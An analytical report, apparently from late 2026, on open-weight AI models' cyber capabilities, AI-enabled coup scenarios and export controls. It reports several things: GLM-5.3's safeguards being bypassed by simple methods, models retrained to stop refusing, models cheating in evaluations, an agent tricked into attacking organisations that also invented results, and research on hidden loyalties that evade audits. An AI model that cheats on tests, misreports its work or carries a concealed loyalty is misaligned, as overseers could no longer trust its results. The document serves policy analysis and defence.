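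K3's lag behind the best closed models depends on whether it is measured by first success or by success rate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and K3 first did so about three months later. But by July the best closed models were completing six or seven runs in ten, while K3 had completed only one run and its success rate was far lower.

An attacker can partly make up for a model's unreliability by running it again. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with p = 0.7 has a 91 per cent chance of succeeding within two runs. With p = 0.1, it takes 22 runs to reach 90 per cent.

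At Moonshot's prices, those 22 runs would cost about $1,500 in total, or $69 each, if 90 per cent of the tokens in each run were cached input, 9 per cent were new input and 1 per cent were output. The eight GB300s that LMSYS tested with coding agents, too few to make a visible difference to any national chip count, could generate enough output for about 47 runs a day.

The calculation is too favourable to K3 in one respect, because a failed attack on a real network may alert its owner and make the next attempt harder. The success rate is also very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

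K3 is much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with advanced hacking, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 was trained on. Even if it is correct, another open developer could train a model for hacking directly.

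### GLM-5.3 and the two Astra models

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's weights in August 2026, after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In April, Lyptus Research had separately estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reported.

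Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The comparison implies a lag of about four months from Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's release. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, because two models may have the same kind of ability without being equally good. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so Epoch's figure is a more reliable measure of the gap.

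Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 6.5 months behind the leader can handle tasks about 40 per cent as long. If the doubling time has since fallen to three months, the figure is about 20 per cent.

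The frontier has moved since the July tests, when the best US models averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran that test itself, so its set-up may have differed from the institutes'. ExploitBench can no longer measure progress at the frontier, but it can still show open models catching up.

AISI had meanwhile built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).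 An error in the set-up gave that run a head start.

AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so how far open models lag on this kind of network is unknown. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear in March or April 2027. That forecast is uncertain because AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps.

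### What the tests leave out

No security team was defending either network. On The Last Ones, the models also faced no defensive software and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if directed to and given initial access. Stronger targets may still withstand the best closed models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Its success rate in tests of evading detection was 52 per cent, barely higher than its predecessor's.

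The tests probably understate what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and it thinks their true ability is slightly higher than it measured. A determined user could adapt the weights for hacking or write better software around them. The tests also gave every model the same number of tokens, although GLM-5.2's are cheaper. For the cost of Opus 4.6's 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 could have used about 185 million. More tokens can help a great deal. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with a limit of ten million.

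Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also break instructions in separate tests. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Closed models cheat too, so it is unclear whether cheating makes the gap between open and closed models look larger or smaller.

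The most important limitation of these tests is that CAISI and AISI switched off the filters that normally surround the closed models, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get a more restricted product. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

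Open models have much weaker safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

The measured gap therefore applies to a government agency that can obtain an unfiltered closed model. For a criminal, or a state whose accounts OpenAI would ban, an open model that complies may well be more useful than a better closed model that usually refuses.

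### What an attacker can do with an older model

Most successful intrusions rely on basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which attackers can exploit without the newest model. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. But in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

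The NCSC's account, reported by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, supports the view that older AI capabilities are enough for cyberattacks. The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with closed models bought from illegal resellers, and exploited only known weaknesses. The AI worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, at little cost.

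The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used open models, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3, which came out the month before the rise began, contributed to it. Attackers have also used closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations and doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because it invented some of them.

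An experiment by Epoch AI shows that an open model can threaten well-maintained software too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the period between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

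The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation, so a first attempt would cost an attacker far more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

### What defenders can do with a head start

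AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models before attackers can download anything as good. For example, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better methods of directing them and filtering their output. In total, the trusted defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

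The pace has continued. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, received more than 1,000 security fixes in a single month. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after so many serious flaws came to light in October that people called it "Black October". He guesses that more people and money were going into patching, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

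But a fix helps only those who install it, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing one can shorten the head start. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on January 1, the developer publishes a fix on March 1, and no open model could have found the flaw unaided until mid-July. If attackers had to find the flaw themselves, anyone who installed the fix by mid-July would be safe. If an open model can work from the published fix, the danger starts on March 1. Users are then exposed until they install the fix, whether that takes someone a week or a hospital six months, and a longer lag between open and closed models would not shorten that exposure.

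The half-year lag still protects targets that an open model cannot break even with a published fix to study. GLM-5.3, for example, could not break Chrome this way. The lag also protects against flaws that only a frontier model can find, provided developers fix them in time. It therefore helps an organisation a great deal if it updates quickly and has no obvious weaknesses, but very little if it is years behind on maintenance.

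Experts disagree about which kind of organisation is typical. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough to use freely. Yet his agency says that good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that current attacks are noisy and easy to detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. The Zero Energy network had fewer of the ordinary weaknesses that the agency's reassurance depends on.

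Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

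A government's cyber defence depends heavily on whether closed developers trust it with their models. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and a government left out of such a programme has to defend itself with models that its attackers can also download. It still benefits from the fixes that better-equipped defenders produce, but it cannot use the newest models to search its own custom-built tax or border systems for vulnerabilities, and nobody else is likely to do that for it.

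## A faction trying to seize power with an open model

A faction that wants to take over a government needs much more than a way into a computer network. There is no documented case of a faction attempting this with an open model, so people who write about the possibility argue from past coups and forecasts of future AI capabilities.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI could do these people's work, someone trying to seize power would no longer need their cooperation.

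The report describes three developments that would make a seizure of power more likely. Leaders could staff an institution with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty and get an army or government to adopt them. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses the top human experts in these fields, which was far beyond anything available in April 2025. Its report doesn't directly discuss open-weight releases, but Forethought says that if everyone had the dangerous capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country because others could keep it in check. Forethought also cites DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that developers with little compute may find it easier to catch up, though it expects the number of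 leading developers to fall overall.

### An office staffed by a downloaded model

Most of the safeguards that Forethought proposes against disloyal use depend on the developer, who would train models to refuse to help with a coup, write limits into government contracts, and keep logs for several people to review. None of this works on a downloaded model, and Özcan and colleagues point out that users can retrain such a model to get past its built-in safeguards. The computing for SEA-LION's extra pre-training would have cost about $27,000, so training a model to obey one office would probably be cheap too.

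Replacing aides with AI would help a plotter keep a plan secret. Suppose each aide who knows of the plan has a 98 per cent chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. If 50 aides know, the chance that none of them talks is 0.98^50, or 36 per cent. If AI does the work of 40 of them, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or 82 per cent. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this kind of change as a smaller "minimum viable coalition". But the plotter would also lose aides who might have warned that the plan was bad.

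The number of chips a faction needs depends on how many people the AI replaces. Forethought notes that an American works about 1,800 hours a year, while an AI system could work all 8,760. The server with eight GB300s that LMSYS tested could run 48 coding agents at once. If each agent did as much in an hour as an official does, which is a generous assumption, that server would do the work of about 230 people.

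| Officials replaced | Agents running all year | GB300s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 48 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 340 |
| 100,000 | 21,000 | 3,400 |
| 1 million | 205,000 | 34,000 |

A national chip count would reveal the hardware a faction needs to replace a whole civil service with AI, but not the much smaller amount needed to replace a general's planning staff. Forethought is mostly concerned with the larger scale. It estimates that by 2030 a leading AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system.

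A faction can download a model for free, but agents running on it can't stand guard outside a parliament. For that, the faction would need soldiers, or robots that it would have to buy, build or capture. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1, but robots that match people at every task still require major technical progress.

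A head of government could use loyal AI more openly than a general could, by replacing officials with it in the name of efficiency. Forethought worries most about this happening in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It hopes that suppliers' terms of service would offer some protection, because a government cannot change them on its own. But if the government runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no supplier can enforce any terms.

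### Hidden loyalties

Open weights matter less for hidden loyalties. A faction has no reason to hide a loyalty in a model that only it uses. To benefit from a hidden loyalty, it would have to persuade other institutions to adopt its altered version of the model.

The faction also risks downloading a model that secretly serves someone else. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with such loyalties, built at three sizes. Auditors who could use the models but not look inside them rarely detected the loyalty, although they did better once they knew whom the model served. Checking the training data was far more reliable. Developers of open-weight models often keep that data private, so a faction or a ministry might be unable to check it.

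### A lead that everyone can download

A model that anyone can download cannot give a faction the advantage of exclusive access. Forethought does not say exactly how far ahead a group would have to be, because the value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance of three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely. If that happened, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

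Epoch AI also put the average lag for open models in early 2026 at four months. At that year's pace of progress, a group using the best open model still had a very capable system despite the lag. In Davidson's faster scenario, the same group might have no chance against a government or company with the newest model.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more general version of this point. If growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. For example, suppose capability at time t is C(t) = 1/(T − t), where T is a date at which the formula would become infinite. The formula must fail before then, but it shows the pattern. The leader's capability, divided by that of a group L months behind, is:

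C(t) / C(t − L) = 1 + L/(T − t)

With a four-month lag, the leader is 17 per cent more capable than the follower when T is 24 months away, twice as capable when T is four months away, and five times as capable when T is one month away. Under exponential growth, the leader's relative advantage would stay constant.

This is why much of the writing on AI and coups is about unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. A faction with a downloaded model would have a much less capable system.

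Even so, two groups with the same weights may not have the same capability. In an appendix, Forethought warns that sharing a model is not enough if only a few people have the inference compute to get the best results from it. If the army holds all 200 of a country's accelerators, parliament can do little with a copy of the weights on a hard drive. The imbalance may matter less for political advice, because Forethought thinks extra workers add less to strategy than to technical research. A parliament with one running copy might get advice nearly as good as a general with 50.

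### A general's office in a weak state

Coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy and autocracy, and they can succeed with very few troops. Forethought cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. In such cases other forces may not intervene because they fear bloodshed, think the plotters have popular support, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late.

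In a country like this, a model several months behind the frontier might be much better than anything the government uses. With one or two servers, a general's office could use it to draft documents, summarise reports and read the messages of known opponents. The model might also be able to break into poorly maintained networks, since Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended ones.

This may not change the outcome much, because small groups of soldiers were able to overthrow governments long before AI, provided other units stood aside. A model can help a plotter predict which commanders are likely to stand aside, but it cannot make them do so. Forethought argues that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable and that AI could help make them seem so. Evidence from propaganda suggests this would be hard, since few of the Chinese police operation's posts attracted much attention. However,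 a general would have fewer people to convince, and only for a short time.

If the army passes its orders from person to person, the general also has no automated command system to take over. After a victory, the general would still need tax collectors, teachers and judges. Even on the generous assumption in the table, 200 GB300s would replace only about 5,800 officials. The general would have to keep most of the old civil service, whose members could strike or resign if they thought the new government illegitimate.

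### A group inside a strong state

In a strong state, the group's opponents would have newer models, more chips, better engineers and a military that is hard to seize through computers. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) writes that as a US Army company commander he was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including helicopters and drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most American military equipment has human operators, is physically secured and is not connected to the internet. Even the drones described as "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them.

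Steckler writes about AI that acts on its own. Human plotters have one advantage over such AI, because some of them may already command troops or control access to the equipment. But they would still have to persuade the crews to obey an illegal order, and Forethought fears that AI will remove this obstacle.

Forethought and Steckler disagree mainly about how quickly armies will automate. Forethought expects competition between countries to push armies to adopt fully autonomous weapons, perhaps before they have proper safeguards. Steckler expects culture, money and bureaucracy to slow this down, and notes that the American nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. If he is right, today's open models will be very old by the time there is a robot army to capture, and its defenders will have had years to study those models.

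Automation could also create a new weakness if many weapons ran on the same open model. Forethought warns that if a single AI project had designed all of an army's autonomous systems, a few flaws could compromise most of them. A popular open model could pose the same risk, and anyone could look for its flaws in advance. Using several unrelated models would reduce this danger.

The post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. More than half of this probability comes from scenarios in which a head of government takes part. In the two most likely of these, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that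 involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

These estimates are partly gut feeling, as nonplus says, and they concern control of the whole world, so they are weak evidence about the chance of a coup in a small country. They do suggest that in a strong state, the people to worry about are those who already have power or access to the best models. If a leading AI company would struggle against its own government, a group with a public model would have much worse odds.

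An open model might still attract insiders because no developer can see their prompts. Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider a coup only after a very capable model without safeguards had identified it as the best way to reach their goals. Restricting access to such models might keep those leaders from getting the idea, but it would not stop a leader who could download a sufficiently capable model and remove its safeguards.

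### Preventing a monopoly or arming plotters

Open weights may make coups less likely by spreading power. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that open models let more people use AI without relying on a handful of rich companies. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, argues that only an open model lets dissidents use AI to plan a protest without exposing their questions to a company that might pass them to the authorities. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists use AI. Some have built tools for organising protests more securely and for communicating when the internet is down, which could be valuable during a coup.

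The opposite view is that open weights strengthen factions trying to seize power. CSET also accepts part of this view, since it attributes the main risks of open models to their being available to anyone. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Effective Altruism Forum post argued that open models would eventually gain similar hacking ability, which would make it easier for small groups to disrupt a state at a critical moment. The first part of this prediction seems to have come true with the release of GLM-5.3 that August.

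*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* also raises concerns about restricting access instead. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it also let a private company decide who could protect themselves. Plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate a company with that much influence.

Forethought would give the public access to AI's political strategy abilities wherever possible, give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military research abilities under the supervision of several government bodies. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot treat these abilities differently, because one model may have all three and everyone can download it on the same day.

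The right conclusion probably depends on the country. In a strong state, a monopoly on the best AI is the greater danger, and open models a few months behind weaken that monopoly, at least while progress is gradual. In a weak state, the courts, opposition parties and newspapers may never have set up a model, so a public release could mostly help whoever prepares first. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need. Open weights therefore protect a country best if its institutions already have machines that can run larger models when a crisis begins.

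### Whose chips are they?

A national chip count doesn't show who controls the chips or what they use them for. Suppose two countries have 1,000 AI chips each. In the first, ten institutions hold 100 each, among them the parliament, the central bank and several universities. In the second, the interior ministry holds 968 and an army unit holds 32. A small group could dominate the use of AI much more easily in the second country. Even the army unit, with only 3 per cent of the chips, might have enough to run Kimi K3.

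Counting chips by owner would help only a little. If the records list the ministry of defence as the owner, they don't show whether the chips serve the minister, the intelligence service or a single colonel. Soldiers who occupy a data centre can also take control of its chips without changing the recorded owner. And a faction that rents chips in another country adds nothing to its own country's total, though the foreign owner could cut it off.

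A country's total number of AI chips is more informative about what could happen after a coup. A new ruler who wanted to replace a million officials with AI would need tens of thousands of chips, which a country with only a few hundred could not supply. The ruler would also need spare parts and new chips from abroad, so foreign suppliers would have some influence over how long the government could last.

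## The 2026 US withdrawal order and China's proposed export controls

Foreign suppliers can withhold models as well as chips. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off its newest closed models, and users around the world lost access to them in one evening. Four months later the Chinese government proposed export controls that could affect which open models foreigners can download in future.

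### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule.

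Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days before. It could not easily restrict use by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it did so late the same Friday. Unlike the chip caps of January 2025, the letter made no exception for close allies.

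Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter and that the government cited national security. According to an Anthropic statement summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the order was justified.

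On June 26 the department authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable, 19 days after disabling it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, had remained available, so most customers could keep working with a slightly older model. The disruption was fairly mild, but a similar letter could have covered Opus too.

### Why chips and contracts gave no protection

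A country with 100,000 accelerators could not have run Fable 5 during those 19 days, because it did not have the weights. A subscription would not have helped, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign customers. Americans also lost both models, although the letter did not restrict their access and the US holds most of the world's AI compute.

The order would not have affected a ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines, because no developer could switch the model off. But that model would have been weaker than Fable, and perhaps weaker than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use. Downloaded weights would have mattered much more if the government had withdrawn all of Anthropic's models, or kept them offline for a year.

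Stored weights also protect a government less if it runs them on rented machines. Mayer Brown warns that the order created uncertainty for cloud companies because it treated giving someone access to a model as an export. If a cloud company had to stop serving a foreign ministry, the ministry could no longer run its open model or anything else on that company's machines, though it could load the same weights elsewhere.

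### What China's draft covers

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) lists 23 of these under AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies but may not export banned ones.

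A ministry spokesperson told reporters that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country (Xinhua, 2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington. Among the 14 proposed bans and 26 proposed restrictions, the spokesperson cited a ban covering AI that generates and alters malicious code and a restriction covering AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

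Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10^26 operations, more than two trillion weights, or capability among the world's top ten. The first matches the one American officials chose for closed weights in January 2025.

The limit on weights may cover more Chinese models than the limit on compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the limit, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, training would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Moonshot would therefore need a licence to export a new model of K3's size even if its training took much less than 10^26 operations.

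The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or their own software | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
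| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Has already published the weights | No export licence |

With an automatic licence, a company can export almost as soon as it has reported its plans. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) likewise reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences and that past ones are not covered by the controls.

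China's draft is nearly the reverse of the American order. The US treated use over the internet as an export, while China would not restrict that use but would control the transfer of the technology itself. A foreign bank could keep sending questions to a restricted model in China, but the developer would need a licence to install the same model in the bank's data centre. The bank would therefore have easier access to the model hosted in China, which China could later cut off, than to a copy the bank could keep.

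Some models might not qualify for an automatic licence. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. In *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban"?*, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) quotes Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, as saying that companies could not export banned technologies. So a developer presumably couldn't publish a model trained on core data.

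The entries on hacking are harder to apply to a general model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can find flaws and build working attacks, although it was not made only for that. If officials applied the ban on AI for malicious code to such models, Chinese companies might have to stop publishing their strongest ones. Limiting the ban to specialised tools would have little effect on open releases.

### Registration and the position in December

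The proposed bans and licences are still a draft, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the commerce ministry specifies. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, which is easier for a sale to a known buyer than for weights that anyone can download.

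Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote a few days later that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the ministry's announcement only requires companies to register before exporting and doesn't mention any decision by officials. Stan reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The claim therefore depends on an account with an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

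The public could comment on the draft until November 15. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so registration was still required and the proposed bans and licences were not yet in force. The announcement did not stop the Chinese company Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model so far, on November 4.

### Will Beijing keep allowing releases?

The draft followed months of discussion about stricter options. According to a July 7 Reuters report summarised by RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, officials had met AI companies to consider licences for, or limits on, advanced models, both open and closed. The officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law. CNAS (2026) adds that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the options went as far as barring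 public release.

The October draft was much milder than that. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the same month, still describes a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written in July, advised users to stop assuming that every future model would be open, though it didn't predict that Chinese open models would disappear. That advice still holds, because a government that grants licences automatically can later decide to review applications.

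Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided whether to do so. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a firm commitment. Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI give security and development equal weight.

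Webster thinks Beijing could already stop a release by legal or other means. If so, Beijing did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and the new catalogue would change its procedures for stopping releases more than its power to stop them.

China also gains from open releases. They put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, draw investors' attention to start-ups, and compete with expensive American services. They also suit developers with too few chips to serve every customer while training their next model, such as Moonshot, which suspended new subscriptions in July. American limits on chip sales may therefore give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights, which benefits countries with spare hardware.

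Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to end open releases because of a cyber threat to China's own interests than because dissidents could use the models, as observers often predict. He doubts the prediction about dissidents because people in China have to verify their identity online, the state watches the platforms where they might organise, and the best models need expensive hardware. When he wrote in August, British and American tests had found Chinese models well behind the best closed ones at hacking, and open models have improved since. If a Chinese open model were used in a serious attack on Chinese companies, the government might well reconsider open releases.

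In the short term, releases look more likely to continue than to stop, given the automatic licences and the November release of K3.1 Pro. But these are a weak guarantee for a government choosing a model to use for ten years.

### The American argument over Chinese open models

Washington could also restrict open models, including Chinese ones. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes concern in Washington about China's progress in AI as more foreign users adopted Chinese open models. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Just Security) describes a wider dispute over whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models.

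Parts of the industry opposed restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft and Nvidia posted on their websites, is dated July 24, a week after Moonshot unveiled K3. It compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. Software projects can send users a correction, but a developer has no control over a model once others have copied it. The letter acknowledges this loss of control, but its comparison leaves out this important difference. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because people who run open models need chips.

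Brookings (2026) similarly argued in August that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. Chinese companies already led in open weights by then, so the argument was more about whether American developers could catch up.

The opponents of restrictions seem to have prevailed for now. The voluntary review process that the White House completed in August apparently leaves out open-weight models. But that process is for reviewing new models and does not settle whether to restrict Chinese ones, which a later administration or Congress could still do.

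A ban's effect on other countries would depend on what it covered. If it only stopped American agencies from using Kimi, a ministry in Kenya would not be affected. If it stopped American companies from hosting Chinese models, it would affect renters everywhere, because a few American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. In that case, a count of chips by owner would be quite informative, since it would show how much of the market renters could no longer use to run Chinese models.

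Restrictions on American developers would remove the main alternative to Chinese models for countries that worry about depending on China. If China also stopped open releases, those countries would have few places to get newer weights.

### What a government can still take away

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. This is true of future models, but a country that depends on the next release has months or years to respond if releases stop, whereas Fable's users had no warning.

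A government can prevent the next release, close a developer's own service, or order local companies to stop hosting the model. The developer can attach stricter terms to new versions, end technical support, or stop fixing faults. None of this removes copies people already have. Licence terms still matter to a company that fears being sued, but much less to a foreign army.

Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about three and a half hours. A ministry could therefore wait to download them until it heard of a coming ban, provided the files were still online. Downloading them early and recording a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, would be safer, because a copy obtained later from an unknown source could contain hidden changes.

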